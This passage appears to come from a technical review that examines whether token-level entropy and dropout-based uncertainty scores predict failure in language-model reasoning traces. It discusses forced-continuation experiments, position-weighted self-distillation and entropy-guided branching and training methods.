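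Each step of this argument can fail. The passes may disagree about harmless wording or agree on a mistake, and the model may correct a wrong step later. The argument makes the assumption plausible, but only experiments can show whether it holds. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues' Stepwise Informativeness Assumption is a different proposal. It concerns how a trace becomes informative about the answer as it grows.

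Uncertainty at a token could still predict whether the final answer is correct, because the information bound limits how much the choice of token reveals once the prefix is known, whereas a warning score compares different prefixes. He and colleagues draw this distinction and report that, in their training data, very high entropy was more common in failed traces than in successful ones. A warning score needs this kind of association, but their comparison combined traces from different problems, so the association could just reflect how hard the problems were.

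### Do small errors add up?

A well-known argument tries to get from local errors to the final answer by multiplication. If a trace has 1,000 steps and each has a 0.999 chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is

$$0.999^{1000}\approx 0.37.$$

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) traces the assumptions behind this model to the AI researcher Yann LeCun. They are that every step has the same chance of being right, independently of the others, and that a single error ruins the result. With a 0.999 chance per step, the chance of success falls to one half after 693 steps. With a 0.9999 chance, it takes 6,931 steps, so small improvements in accuracy per step make much longer traces possible.

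The error rate in this argument is different from the model's uncertainty at a single token. An even split between "has" and "buys" doesn't mean a 50% chance of error, and multiplying the token probabilities gives the probability of that exact text, not of a correct answer.

Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, also object to treating all tokens alike. They argue that only a small share of tokens are consequential, and that their number grows more slowly than the length of the text. Suppose a text has 20 such tokens, each with a 2% chance of error, and the other tokens are harmless. The chance of success is 0.67, and adding a thousand harmless tokens doesn't change it. They admit that nobody has measured the number of consequential tokens and the error rates together on one benchmark, so this alternative is plausible but not yet established.

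Whether independence matters depends on what the 0.999 refers to. If it is the chance that a step is right given that all earlier steps were right, multiplying gives the exact chance of an error-free trace, even if the steps aren't independent. If it is the average accuracy of steps across all traces, almost any share of traces could be error-free. One trace in a thousand could be wrong at every step and the rest perfect, so 99.9% would be error-free. Or every trace could contain exactly one error, so none would be error-free.

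Errors do cluster in practice. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) reports an error rate of 3.1% after a correct step and 8.9% after a wrong one. If each step depends only on the one before, this much clustering barely changes the chance of 20 error-free steps, which is 53%, compared with 51% for independent errors at the same average rate.

Error rates can also change over the course of a task. Sinha and colleagues had models keep a running total over many turns and planted errors in the earlier turns. The more errors they planted, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Recent models trained to reason before answering did not show this effect.

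Self-correction is a more serious problem for the multiplication argument. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) has to assume that later tokens never undo an earlier error. Suppose instead that each step has a chance $a$ of taking a sound trace off course and a chance $b$ of bringing a faulty one back. If $q_t$ is the chance that the trace is on course after $t$ steps, then

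$$q_{t+1}=(1-a)\,q_t+b\,(1-q_t),$$

and $q_t$ approaches $b/(a+b)$ instead of zero. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) derives the same recursion for a model that repeatedly revises a complete answer, and *Deep Self-Evolving Reasoning* (2025) describes a similar process. With $a=0.001$ and no recovery, the chance of being on course after 1,000 steps is 0.37. It rises to 0.57 if $b$ is also 0.001, and to 0.91 if $b$ is 0.01.

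In one trace from Ko and colleagues, Qwen3-4B's estimated viability fell to 0.16 on a competition problem, then recovered to 0.80 after the model wrote "But wait" and began to correct its arithmetic. Because viability is a martingale, at most one in five continuations from a viability of 0.16 can ever reach 0.80. Ko and colleagues found at least one cliff in 358 traces, and 32.4% of those traces still ended correctly, though false cliffs probably inflate that figure.

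The chance that a model recovers from an error depends on whether it will notice the error later, which the next-token distribution at the time of the error may not reveal. Even clear evidence of a mistake may not lead to recovery. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, used a language model to annotate 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents. In 72% of the runs, evidence contradicting the error appeared before the run failed, and in 88% of those no agent acted on that evidence. They studied only failures, so these figures don't show how often agents recover.

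## What did a direct test with forced continuations find?

Liu and colleagues tested whether local scores predict viability. They scored positions in Qwen3-4B traces and sampled continuations from those positions. The scores included entropy, dropout mutual information and Dirichlet precision.

Liu and colleagues wanted to improve a training method. In distillation, a student model learns to imitate a teacher's next-token predictions. In on-policy self-distillation, the student writes a trace, and the teacher is the same model with the correct answer added to its prompt. The student then learns from the teacher's prediction at every token of the trace. Some versions treat tokens differently where the teacher's entropy is high. Liu and colleagues doubted that this makes sense, since entropy can be high simply because several good continuations exist.

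### How the experiment worked

1. Qwen3-4B solved 84 problems under an ordinary prompt. Of these, 24 came from MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, and 60 from the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, a harder American school competition. The model took the most likely token at each step, and sampled only if that gave no answer within 16,000 tokens.
2. The researchers kept the 62 traces that ended in the correct answer.
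3. They ran the model over each trace again with the correct answer in the prompt, and recorded its predictions.
4. In each trace they chose up to five positions with high top-16 entropy, at least 64 tokens apart. The second most likely token had to have a probability of at least 0.02, and at least a tenth of the top token's.
5. At each position they took the teacher's three most likely tokens. They forced each one in turn after the ordinary prompt and the trace so far, and sampled six continuations.

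The continuations had to run without the answer in the prompt, because a model that can see the answer recovers from almost any token.

A position counted as failing if each of its three tokens had a viability below 0.40, meaning at most two of that token's six continuations succeeded. It counted as harmless if at least two of the tokens had a viability of 0.75 or more, meaning five or six continuations succeeded for each. Liu and colleagues excluded all other positions, which removed one problem entirely and left 8 failing and 271 harmless positions in 61 problems.

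The dropout scores and the Dirichlet precision came from the injected dropout described earlier (five passes with a rate of 0.1 in the last four layers). The researchers also scored each position by how early it came, as a fraction of the trace's length. They took every score relative to its problem's average to control for difficulty.

| Score | AUROC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive entropy | 0.51 | 0.50 to 0.84 |
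| Dropout mutual information | 0.51 | 0.50 to 0.62 |
| Dirichlet precision | 0.54 | 0.50 to 0.69 |
| Top-16 entropy | 0.57 | 0.51 to 0.72 |
| Early position | 0.83 | 0.66 to 0.95 |

The local scores did little or no better than chance. The failing positions tended to come early in the trace, so position alone separated them from the harmless ones fairly well.

### What can eight failing positions show?

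With eight failing positions, moving just one from the top of the ranking to the bottom would lower the AUROC by 0.125. Even if all the positions were independent, a score with no predictive value would have an AUROC between 0.30 and 0.70 in 95% of experiments of this size. The AUROC for position itself is well outside that range. The AUROCs for the local scores are inside it, but a moderately useful score could easily fall there too.

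The intervals come from a bootstrap, which redraws the 61 problems at random 2,000 times and recalculates the AUROC each time. Entropy's interval runs up to 0.84, so entropy could still predict failure as well as position does. The evidence against dropout mutual information is stronger, since its interval ends at 0.62.

None of the intervals goes below 0.50, which is odd because a score with an AUROC of 0.51 should fall below 0.50 in many of the redrawn samples. The calculation probably reverses any score that comes out worse than chance. If so, these results don't show whether failing positions had slightly higher or slightly lower entropy than harmless ones.

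The labels are less noisy than six continuations per token might suggest, because a position needs matching results from several tokens to get a label. If all three tokens had a true viability of 0.5, the position would be labeled failing only 4% of the time and harmless only 3% of the time, and would otherwise be excluded. At most 31 positions were excluded, so probably no more than one or two of the eight failing positions got that label by chance in this way.

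### What counted as a failing position

The labels don't identify the positions where the choice of token matters most. If one of the three tokens always leads to the right answer and the other two never do, the position is neither failing nor harmless, so the experiment excludes it. If two tokens succeed and the third always fails, the position counts as harmless.

At a failing position, the model usually goes wrong whichever of the three tokens comes next, so the AUROCs measure how well a score detects a bad prefix. As the previous section explained, entropy limits how much the choice of next token can affect the outcome, but it doesn't measure how likely the model is to succeed from that prefix. We would therefore expect a low AUROC, and it doesn't show whether entropy helps to find the choices that decide the outcome.

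Liu and colleagues also plotted failure rates for a broader set of positions, without sorting them into two groups. Failures were again more common early in the trace, but the failure rate barely changed with the local scores. So the null result doesn't depend entirely on the thresholds.

### Was the test fair to the local scores?

Selecting only positions with high top-16 entropy put entropy at a disadvantage against location in the trace as a predictor. The experiment could test whether very high entropy is worse than high entropy, but not whether high entropy is worse than the almost zero entropy at thousands of other positions. Location kept most of its range because the candidates could come from anywhere in the trace before the final answer.

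Starting from high-entropy positions also leaves out confident mistakes. *TIP* (2026), a paper on choosing tokens for distillation, describes the same blind spot in entropy-based methods, which miss tokens where the student is confident but the teacher disagrees.

A second problem is that the scores come from the model with the correct answer in its prompt, while the continuations come from the model without it. Seeing the answer could remove the teacher's uncertainty about which method to use but leave its uncertainty about wording. If so, the same scores computed under the ordinary prompt might predict viability better. The setup is reasonable for distillation, where the teacher does see the answer, but a system that monitors a model and decides whether to abandon a trace has only the ordinary prompt.

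The results for mutual information and Dirichlet precision also apply only to injected dropout. The experiment didn't include an ensemble of separately trained models, nor a trained prior or evidential network. It used only one 4-billion-parameter model.

### Why position predicts failure on correct traces

Position did well partly because the experiment used only correct traces. Let $V_t$ be the viability after $t$ tokens and $V_0$ the viability of the question alone. A prefix turns up among successful traces in proportion to its viability, so the average viability at step $t$ is

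$$\mathbb E[V_t\mid\text{success}]=\frac{\mathbb E[V_t^2]}{V_0},\qquad \mathbb E[V_t\mid\text{failure}]=\frac{V_0-\mathbb E[V_t^2]}{1-V_0}.$$

Viability is a martingale, so its average over all traces stays at $V_0$. But individual values spread out towards 0 and 1 as the outcome becomes settled, so $\mathbb E[V_t^2]$ can rise but never fall. Average viability therefore tends to rise along successful traces and fall along failed ones.

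Suppose a question starts with a viability of 0.6, and by the halfway point, half of its traces have a viability of 0.9 and the other half 0.3. Average viability at that point is 0.75 among traces that eventually succeed and 0.375 among those that fail. A researcher who looked only at successful traces would conclude that later positions are safer, and one who looked only at failed traces would conclude the opposite.

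The formulas assume that the model samples its traces and its continuations in the same way. In this experiment, the original traces came mostly or partly from choosing the most likely token at each step, while the continuations were sampled at temperature 1. This difference probably makes the effect of position stronger. A continuation from an early position has to generate most of the solution with the riskier temperature-1 sampling, while one from a late position starts from a nearly complete solution. Early continuations also have more text to fit within the length limit.

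The trend reverses on failed traces. In *Inject a Turn, Not a Token*, Jeon, Cho and colleagues (2026) took wrong traces by the same model, Qwen3-4B, on AIME 2026, cut each trace at ten evenly spaced points, and sampled 16 continuations from each point. In the traces they show, continuations from early prefixes often succeeded, but the success rate then dropped sharply and stayed low. *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026) uses a similar design to measure how accuracy declines as a wrong prefix grows. It samples 32 continuations from each of nine points in one wrong answer to each of 131 questions.

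Late prefixes can also contain so much of the solution that there is little left to get wrong. *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (2026) cut successful traces on puzzles whose answer is an arithmetic expression. Continuations succeeded 61.7% of the time when the cut came just before the answer's first operator, and 99.9% when it came just after. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) describes the same behaviour in examples where the model kept the first three-quarters of a solution and rewrote the rest. The model often repeated the same reasoning and answer when the original solution was correct, and usually made a similar error when it was flawed.

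Models may also find it hardest to recover from a distraction at the very start of a trace. *Off-Trajectory Reasoning* (2025) inserted a stretch of distracting reasoning at different points and checked whether the model still reached the right answer. In one of its comparisons, all five models recovered least often when the distraction came at the very beginning. R1-Qwen-1.5B recovered 44% of the time there and 62% to 67% of the time at later points. For each model, most of the improvement came between the start and the 20% mark, rather than steadily across the trace.

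Relative position still isn't useful as a live warning, because it depends on the final length of the trace, which is unknown until the model stops writing. Token 2,000 is halfway through a trace of 4,000 tokens but only an eighth of the way through one of 16,000. The number of tokens written so far is known, but it is a different score, and Liu and colleagues didn't report how well it predicts failure. This problem doesn't arise in distillation, where the student finishes its trace before training on it begins.

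### Other tests with continuations

The closest thing to a replication found a somewhat better result for entropy. *ExTra* (Hu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) used Qwen3-1.7B on 22 hard MATH-500 problems that the model solved only some of the time. The researchers sampled 32 traces per problem and cut them at 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of their steps. Filtering left 600 prefixes, and they estimated the viability of each from 16 continuations.

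They then compared 21 scores by their rank correlation with viability within each problem, where 0 means no relationship and −1 means a higher score always goes with lower viability. The average token entropy over the whole prefix had the strongest correlation, at −0.229. Several other scores used the correct answer, and none of their correlations went beyond 0.1 in either direction.

This design avoids two of the main weaknesses in the experiment by Liu and colleagues. The problems had both correct and incorrect traces, and the researchers didn't select the cut points for high entropy. But the correlation is weak. At −0.229, it accounts for about 5% of the variation in ranks, although noise in the viability estimates makes the relationship look weaker than it is. The evidence is also weaker than the reported p-value of 0.002 suggests, because this score was the best of 21. A standard correction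 multiplies the p-value by 21, which raises it to 0.042.

The successful score is an average over everything written so far, which may be hundreds or thousands of tokens. It supports the idea that prefixes written with less uncertainty are somewhat better places to continue from, but it provides little evidence about a single token. Hu and colleagues also used the score in reinforcement learning, restarting hard problems from low-entropy prefixes. On its own, this raised average accuracy on six benchmarks by 0.9 points compared with ordinary training, but lowered the share of problems solved at least once in 16 attempts by 1.2 points.

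Some evidence does connect entropy at particular places in a trace to errors. *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a stronger model, with human checks, to judge each paragraph of reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. Average entropy jumped at the paragraph where the reasoning first went wrong. For more than 20% of the failed traces, at least one new continuation from the last valid paragraph reached the right answer.

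A jump in average entropy doesn't show how many correct paragraphs have equally high entropy, which determines the number of false alarms. The score also covers a paragraph that already contains the error, so it is closer to detecting a wrong step than to predicting viability.

Zhu and colleagues also found that over 85% of these errors began in the first 30% of the trace. This seems to agree with the finding that early positions are riskier, but part of it comes from measuring position as a fraction of the trace. The model kept writing long after it went wrong, which made the error's relative position earlier. An error at token 1,000 is halfway through a 2,000-token trace but only a tenth of the way through a 10,000-token one.

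In *REWIND*, Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested entropy as a guide to where a model should start rewriting. Their method finds the token with the highest entropy in a response and looks back up to five tokens for the sharpest rise in entropy. It then cuts the response at a nearby punctuation mark or line break and regenerates the rest. It uses a rule based on the model's own probabilities to determine whether to keep the new version.

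With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Ding and colleagues' method reached 77.6% accuracy on MATH-500, compared with 72.6% for a method that cuts at random. However, both methods made ten random attempts on each block of text, and Ding and colleagues then added one guided by entropy, so some of the gain may come from the extra attempt. The best place to cut is just before a mistake, where viability is still high, so a good place to rewrite isn't necessarily a prefix with low viability.

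### Training with position weights

Liu and colleagues turned their finding into a training method, position-weighted on-policy self-distillation. It gives less weight to the teacher's predictions early in a trace. If $r$ is the position as a fraction of the trace's length, the weight is

$$w(r)=0.25+0.75\,\sigma\!\left(\frac{r-0.30}{0.10}\right),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

The weight is about 0.29 at the start, 0.63 at the 30% mark and 0.96 at the 60% mark. The method averages the loss within each trace before averaging across traces, so that long traces don't count more than short ones.

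They compared it with equal weights and with two methods that use entropy. EOPD changes the form of the loss at tokens where the teacher's entropy is high. REOPOLD treats the ratio between the teacher's and student's probabilities as a reward and uses entropy to choose which tokens to train on. The table gives average accuracy (%) over 12 attempts per problem. HMMT is another American mathematics competition, harder for these models than AIME.

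| Method | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 95.33 | 75.19 | 66.67 | 43.89 | 70.27 |
| Position weights, default | 95.34 | 76.20 | 67.78 | 43.33 | 70.66 |
| Position weights, stronger | 95.53 | 75.19 | 67.59 | 45.37 | 70.92 |
| EOPD | 95.33 | 73.61 | 65.65 | 41.94 | 69.13 |
| REOPOLD | 95.09 | 73.98 | 62.13 | 41.39 | 68.15 |

With the default position weights, accuracy rose by 1.0 point on AIME 2024 and 1.1 on AIME 2025, but fell by 0.6 on HMMT 2025. On HMMT, majority-vote accuracy rose by 1.1 points, but the share of problems solved at least once in 12 attempts fell by 4.4. A stronger discount on early tokens raised average accuracy on HMMT by 1.5 points but gave no gain on AIME 2024. Without retuning, the default weights also improved the four-benchmark average by 0.35 points on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and 0.50 on Olmo-3-7B-Think.

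The gains are small. Each AIME has 30 problems, and the researchers repeated the 12 attempts three times, so an improvement of 1.0 point is 11 more correct answers out of 1,080. The repetitions changed only the sampling at evaluation, so they don't show how much the result would vary between training runs. The experiment that suggested the weights also used problems from MATH-500 and both AIMEs, so HMMT was the only new benchmark. The default weights didn't improve average accuracy there.

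It is also unclear whether position is the cause. On AIME 2024, position weights without the change in averaging scored 74.54, and the change in averaging without position weights scored 74.72. Equal weights scored 75.19, and only the combination of the two changes did better. If discounting early tokens were useful, one would expect it to help on its own.

The training traces also differ from those in the experiment. The method trains on whatever the student writes, including wrong traces, where viability tends to fall with position. It also stops each trace at 1,024 tokens, whereas the traces in the experiment could run to 16,000. A token near the end of a training trace gets nearly full weight, even though it might come early in the solution if the student were allowed to finish.

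EOPD matched equal weights on MATH-500 and did worse on the other three benchmarks, while REOPOLD did worse on all four. On average, EOPD scored 1.1 points lower than equal weights, and REOPOLD scored 2.1 points lower. These results count somewhat against using entropy to control distillation, but both methods also change the loss in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of entropy. Sengupta and colleagues average dropout mutual information over all the tokens in a sequence before deciding whether to train on it, so their distillation method doesn't rely on the score at any single token.

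In another distillation experiment, training on early tokens worked better than training on whole traces or on high-entropy tokens. In *Less is More*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B to imitate Qwen3-1.7B on only the first 100 tokens of each trace. Accuracy on MATH-500 was 65.85%, compared with 62.35% for training on whole traces. Training on the 100 highest-entropy tokens from anywhere in the trace gave 63.30% using the teacher's entropy and 62.70% using the student's.

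They attribute the advantage of early tokens to the teacher's difficulty in continuing the student's work. The teacher solved 65.3% of the problems alone, 62.7% when it took over after 100 tokens by the student, and 51.75% after 300, close to the student's own 50.95%. Some decline is unavoidable, because a teacher that takes over at the end of a trace can only match the student's score.

In the self-distillation study, the teacher could see the answer, and the reliability test covered only traces where the student was already succeeding. The teacher in this study was a stronger model that couldn't see the answer and had to continue whatever the student wrote, right or wrong. Choosing tokens by position worked better than choosing them by entropy in both studies, but the preferred positions were at opposite ends of the trace, so neither weighting is safe to use in a new training setup without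 testing it there.

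## Are high-entropy tokens the points where an answer is decided?

The forced-continuation test looked for prefixes where the model usually fails whatever it writes next. A token can also be decisive, meaning that one choice leads to the right answer and another doesn't. Entropy limits how much the choice of next token can determine whether the answer is right, so high-entropy tokens are the natural place to look for decisive ones.

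Much of the research calls high-entropy tokens "forking tokens", but some researchers use that name for tokens whose replacement would change the outcome. Only experiments can show whether replacing a high-entropy token would change the outcome, though the shared name makes it easy to assume so.

### What high-entropy tokens are

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, had Qwen3-8B solve AIME problems at temperature 1 and computed the entropy at more than a million tokens. Just over half of the tokens had entropy below 0.01 nats, and a fifth had entropy above 0.672 nats.

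They then ranked the common tokens by average entropy. Words that connect steps or introduce assumptions, such as "wait", "however", "thus", "because" and "suppose", ranked near the top, while word endings, fragments of code and parts of mathematical expressions ranked near the bottom. This is unsurprising, since many words can reasonably start a sentence but only one number correctly completes "3 × 12 =".

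Under normal sampling, very little is decided at the low-entropy half of the tokens. When entropy is below 0.01, the most likely token has a probability of at least 0.9987, so sampling that token can change viability by at most 0.0013.

The 0.672 threshold is a much less reliable boundary. It is the 80th percentile of this sample, and the entropy of a choice between two tokens exceeds it only if the split is 60–40 or closer. A 70–30 split has an entropy of 0.611 and falls below the threshold, even if one token always leads to the right answer and the other never does.

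To test whether high-entropy tokens matter, Wang and colleagues gave tokens above an entropy threshold their own sampling temperature. Lowering the temperature at these tokens reduced accuracy on AIME much more than lowering it at the others. Raising it at these tokens worked much better than raising it at the others, where a higher temperature could make the model write nonsense.

Part of this result is arithmetic, because changing the temperature has no effect when two tokens are equally likely. If their probabilities are 0.99 and 0.01, a temperature of 0.5 barely affects what the model writes, but a temperature of 2 makes the unlikely token nine times as common. If that token is a wrong digit, errors add up quickly over four-fifths of a trace.

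Lowering the temperature at high-entropy tokens reduces accuracy, which is better evidence. If all these tokens only affected wording, making them less random should hardly change accuracy. So some of them probably do affect whether the answer is correct, but the test changes them all at once and can't identify which.

### Training on the top fifth

Wang and colleagues also used entropy to choose which tokens to train on. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model writes several solutions to a problem and a program checks the final answers. Training makes the tokens in correct solutions more likely and those in incorrect solutions less likely. The researchers compared ordinary training with a version that updates the model only on the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy in each batch.

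| Base model | Accuracy, all tokens | Accuracy, top fifth | Length, all tokens | Length, top fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 53.7 | 54.2 | 4,022 | 5,508 |
| Qwen3-14B | 61.4 | 64.4 | 4,752 | 7,628 |
| Qwen3-32B | 66.6 | 70.7 | 5,849 | 7,227 |

The figures are average accuracy (%) and average response length in tokens over six mathematics benchmarks. The largest gain was on AIME 2025, where the 32B model's accuracy rose from 45.6% to 56.7%. Training the 8B model on only the other four-fifths of the tokens worked much worse than ordinary training.

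A comparison by Fu and colleagues suggests the same conclusion. They tested a method that gives less weight to very uncertain tokens. On a 1.5B model, its average accuracy was 43.5%, compared with 48.4% for ordinary training. On a 7B model, the averages were 55.6% and 58.9%.

These are good reasons to train on high-entropy tokens, but they don't show that entropy predicts errors. In this method, entropy only selects the tokens to update. The program that checks the answer determines whether each token becomes more or less likely.

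Suppose the model solves the baker problem twice, writing "has" in a correct solution and "buys" in an incorrect one. The model gave the two words equal probability both times, so entropy at that token can't be used to tell which solution is correct. Training on these solutions makes "has" slightly more likely and "buys" slightly less. If the choice doesn't affect correctness, the reverse happens just as often in other samples, and the updates roughly cancel out. Most tokens in the top fifth by entropy could therefore be harmless, even if that fifth as a whole is the best part of the trace to train on.

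Low-entropy tokens also contribute little to training. When the model samples a token, the update to the logits is proportional to the difference between the sampled token and the predicted probabilities. The expected squared size of this difference is 0.5 for an even split between two tokens and 0.002 for a 0.999–0.001 split. A token can be essential to the calculation and still produce almost no update, because the model already writes it nearly every time.

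The gains may also come partly from longer reasoning, since the 14B model wrote 61% more text after training on the fifth of tokens with the highest entropy. Wang and colleagues suggest that selecting these tokens keeps the model trying different approaches. This is a plausible explanation of how the model learns, but a warning score has to identify the traces that are about to fail.

### Replacing tokens and watching the answer

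The direct way to find decisive tokens is to replace tokens and see whether the final answer changes. Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) did this with GPT-3.5 on seven tasks in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*. They generated one answer and substituted the likely alternatives at each token position. They then sampled continuations from every alternative and recorded how the distribution of final answers changed along the text. Finally, they used a statistical model to detect abrupt changes in that distribution.

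In one example, the model had to name an actor. For the first 33 tokens, its most common final answer was Robin Tunney, which was correct. At token 34, the distribution of final answers collapsed to Mia Sara, which was wrong. Bigelow and colleagues found such changes in many answers, sometimes at punctuation marks or spaces.

Some of the abrupt changes in studies like this are probably noise. With 20 continuations, the standard error of an answer's estimated probability can be as high as 0.11, so neighbouring positions can easily appear to differ by 0.1 or more. When Bigelow and colleagues sampled up to 1,000 continuations per alternative in the 2026 follow-up, the curves became smooth nearly everywhere, though a few sharp changes remained. The differences between separate batches also shrank with sample size at almost exactly the rate expected from sampling noise.

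The remaining changes were real but uncommon. The follow-up covered 100 multiple-choice questions, and its analysis of changes of at least 0.20 in the answer distribution used only 21 of them. When the researchers sampled only every 16 tokens, their estimates near these changes became so inaccurate that they effectively missed them. Bigelow and colleagues cite several other studies, including *Thought Anchors* (2025), as showing the same general pattern, in which a few steps strongly affect the outcome and many others don't.

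The earlier limit on changes in viability applies to any final answer, so a token can shift the distribution of final answers by more than 0.10 only if the model gave it a probability below 0.90, which means an entropy of at least 0.33 nats. For a shift of 0.20, the minimum entropy is 0.50 nats. Large shifts along the model's own path therefore can't happen where the model is nearly certain, but they can happen at entropies below the 0.672 threshold. This makes the "cliffs" that Ko and colleagues found at nearly certain tokens poor evidence that decisive tokens can look certain.

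However, the follow-up didn't test alternative tokens with a probability below 0.05, so its resampling would miss a rare "Wait" that turns a failing trace into a correct one.

There is also a limit on how many high-entropy tokens can be decisive. As explained earlier, all the tokens in a trace together carry at most 0.693 nats of information about whether its answer is correct. On average, then, at most seven tokens per trace can carry 0.1 nats or more. An even choice between two options with viabilities of 0.72 and 0.28 carries about that much. If a fifth of the tokens in a long trace have high entropy, nearly all of them must carry less than 0.1 nats.

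### Filtering out the false alarms

Researchers who use entropy to guide a search encounter these false alarms. Their methods branch at uncertain positions, starting several continuations that share the preceding text. When the uncertainty affects only phrasing, branching wastes computation on different wordings of the same solution.

In *TreeAdv*, Cao, Ruan and colleagues (2026) list tokens where their method never branches, however high the entropy, including white space, brackets and the LaTeX commands that format mathematics. They found that branching at these tokens rarely produces meaningful alternatives. But if some of the changes that Bigelow and colleagues found at spaces and punctuation are real, a fixed list will occasionally exclude a decisive token.

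They also set a high threshold, which starts at 1.4 nats and falls to 1.0 during training. An even choice between four tokens has an entropy of 1.39 nats, and a choice between two has at most 0.69. The method therefore never branches where the choice is only between a plus and a minus sign, even if the answer depends on it.

For comparison, Cao and colleagues branched at the line breaks after sentences instead of at high-entropy tokens. Accuracy improved less in the later stages of training than with entropy-based branching, which suggests that entropy helps identify where to branch beyond what formatting alone provides. However, the two methods overlapped, because the entropy-based one also branched only after a delimiter, such as a full stop followed by a line break.

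*Entropy-Tree* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) filters out words such as "the" and "it", where the model may be uncertain about grammar rather than the solution. The filter uses attention weights, which determine how much the model draws on each earlier token. It finds the largest weight that the most likely next token gives to any earlier token. The method branches only if both this weight and the entropy are high.

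With 20 attempts per problem, it found a correct answer more often than independent sampling in 15 of 21 comparisons, tied in four and did worse in two. On MATH-500, it raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score from 80.6% to 83.4% but lowered the 14B version's from 88.4% to 85.6%.

Wei and colleagues also found that branching at random positions worked much worse, which they take as confirmation that high-entropy tokens are "decision forks". A simpler explanation is that the random branches introduced errors that normal sampling avoids. Their method branches by forcing the few most likely tokens, and at a random position the model is often almost certain, so the second most likely token may well be a mistake. This explanation holds only if the random version also forced these tokens. They also found that raising the entropy threshold from the 80th to the 90th percentile made performance worse, which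 fits poorly with the idea that more entropy means a more important decision. They attribute this to branching later in the solution.

Averaging entropy over several tokens is another way to filter out isolated false alarms. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *ARES*, use the average over the next $w$ tokens:

$$\bar H_{t:w}=\frac1w\sum_{\tau=t}^{t+w-1}H_\tau .$$

Suppose a line break has an entropy of 1.2 and the next three tokens have 0.02 each, so the four-token average is 0.315. Four tokens with entropies of 0.7, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.6 average 0.6, although none is as uncertain as the line break.

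Chen and colleagues found that windows of 4 to 8 tokens were better than single tokens at identifying what they call reasoning-critical tokens. They measured this by F1, which combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of targets found. Windows of 16 to 32 tokens included too many low-entropy tokens. They also note that "but" and "however" can have very low entropy even when they mark a major change of direction, so single-token entropy can miss important tokens as well as flag harmless ones.

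This supports using windows to find changes in the reasoning, but their examples of important tokens are words such as "assume" and "conclude". Finding such words is different from finding the tokens that change the final answer. A window that starts at the current token also can't be scored until the model has written the rest of it, although a delay of a few tokens is rarely a problem in a long trace.

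Chen and colleagues found that correct responses had fewer high-entropy tokens than incorrect ones on easy problems, but more on hard problems. Correct responses to hard problems were also longer, so they had more room for uncertain tokens. Even so, a rule that treats many uncertain tokens as a warning would often be wrong on hard problems.

### Branching by token or by sentence

High-entropy tokens also tend to occur close together. Yu, Jang and Yu (2026), in *Difficulty-Adaptive Tree-Structured Policy Optimization for Expanding Reasoning Coverage in RLVR*, tested whether this makes them poor places to branch. They had Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct write one solution to each AIME 2026 problem, chose four branch points in each solution, and sampled four continuations from each point. This gave 17 solutions per problem, including the original. They counted a problem as solved if any of the 17 was correct,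 and ran the experiment five times.

One version branched at the four tokens with the highest entropy. Another branched at the start of the four sentences with the highest average entropy. Yu and colleagues added a control to separate the effect of clustering from the effect of the entropy score. It still chose high-entropy tokens but spaced them at least 5% or 10% of the solution's length apart.

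| Branch points | Problems solved (%) | Diversity of continuations |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 10.0 | 0.080 |
| Evenly spaced | 13.3 | 0.085 |
| Steps with high attention | 14.7 | 0.087 |
| Token entropy | 12.0 | 0.107 |
| Token entropy, at least 5% apart | 14.0 | 0.104 |
| Token entropy, at least 10% apart | 15.3 | 0.101 |
| Sentence entropy | 17.3 | 0.105 |

Choosing branch points by token entropy produced the continuations that differed most in meaning, but it solved fewer problems than spacing the branch points evenly. This illustrates that a token can be ambiguous without being a useful place to branch.

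Branch points chosen by token entropy were more clustered, with 23.6% of pairs separated by at most 5% of the solution's length, compared with 12.9% for sentence entropy and 8.9% for random points. If all four points come after the same mistake, every continuation has to recover from it. Spreading the points out makes it more likely that at least one comes before the mistake.

Forcing the points apart closed more than half of the gap between token and sentence entropy. Yu and colleagues argue that the rest of the gap shows that sentence entropy is better at finding meaningful decisions, but the evidence for this is weak. Of 150 attempts at AIME's 30 problems per method, 18 succeeded with token entropy, 23 with token entropy and points at least 10% apart, and 26 with sentence entropy. A difference of three could easily be chance, especially since the attempts repeat the same problems. The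 methods also differ in more than the score, because sentence entropy restarts from the beginning of a sentence, whereas token entropy keeps the words before the uncertain token.

Branching at random points solved 15 problems, only slightly fewer than the 18 solved by branching at points chosen by token entropy. The gap was much larger in the experiment by Wei and colleagues. Here the model sampled the next token normally after each branch point, so branching at random didn't force an unlikely token into the text. This makes it more plausible that the large gap in the experiment by Wei and colleagues came from errors introduced by forced tokens, although the models and problems were different too.

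Yu and colleagues also trained a model with each branching method. On MATH-500, average accuracy was 63.5% with sentence entropy, 61.3% with token entropy and 61.5% with random positions. Sentence entropy did better in both experiments, while token entropy showed no clear advantage over random positions.

### Counting only correct diversity

Fu and colleagues make a more basic criticism, which is that token entropy doesn't distinguish between several correct solutions and several different mistakes. They define their alternative, effective entropy, as

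$$H_{\text{eff}}=-\sum_{o} r(o)\,\pi(o)\ln\pi(o),$$

where $\pi(o)$ is the probability of a complete trace $o$, and $r(o)$ is 1 if its answer is correct and 0 otherwise.

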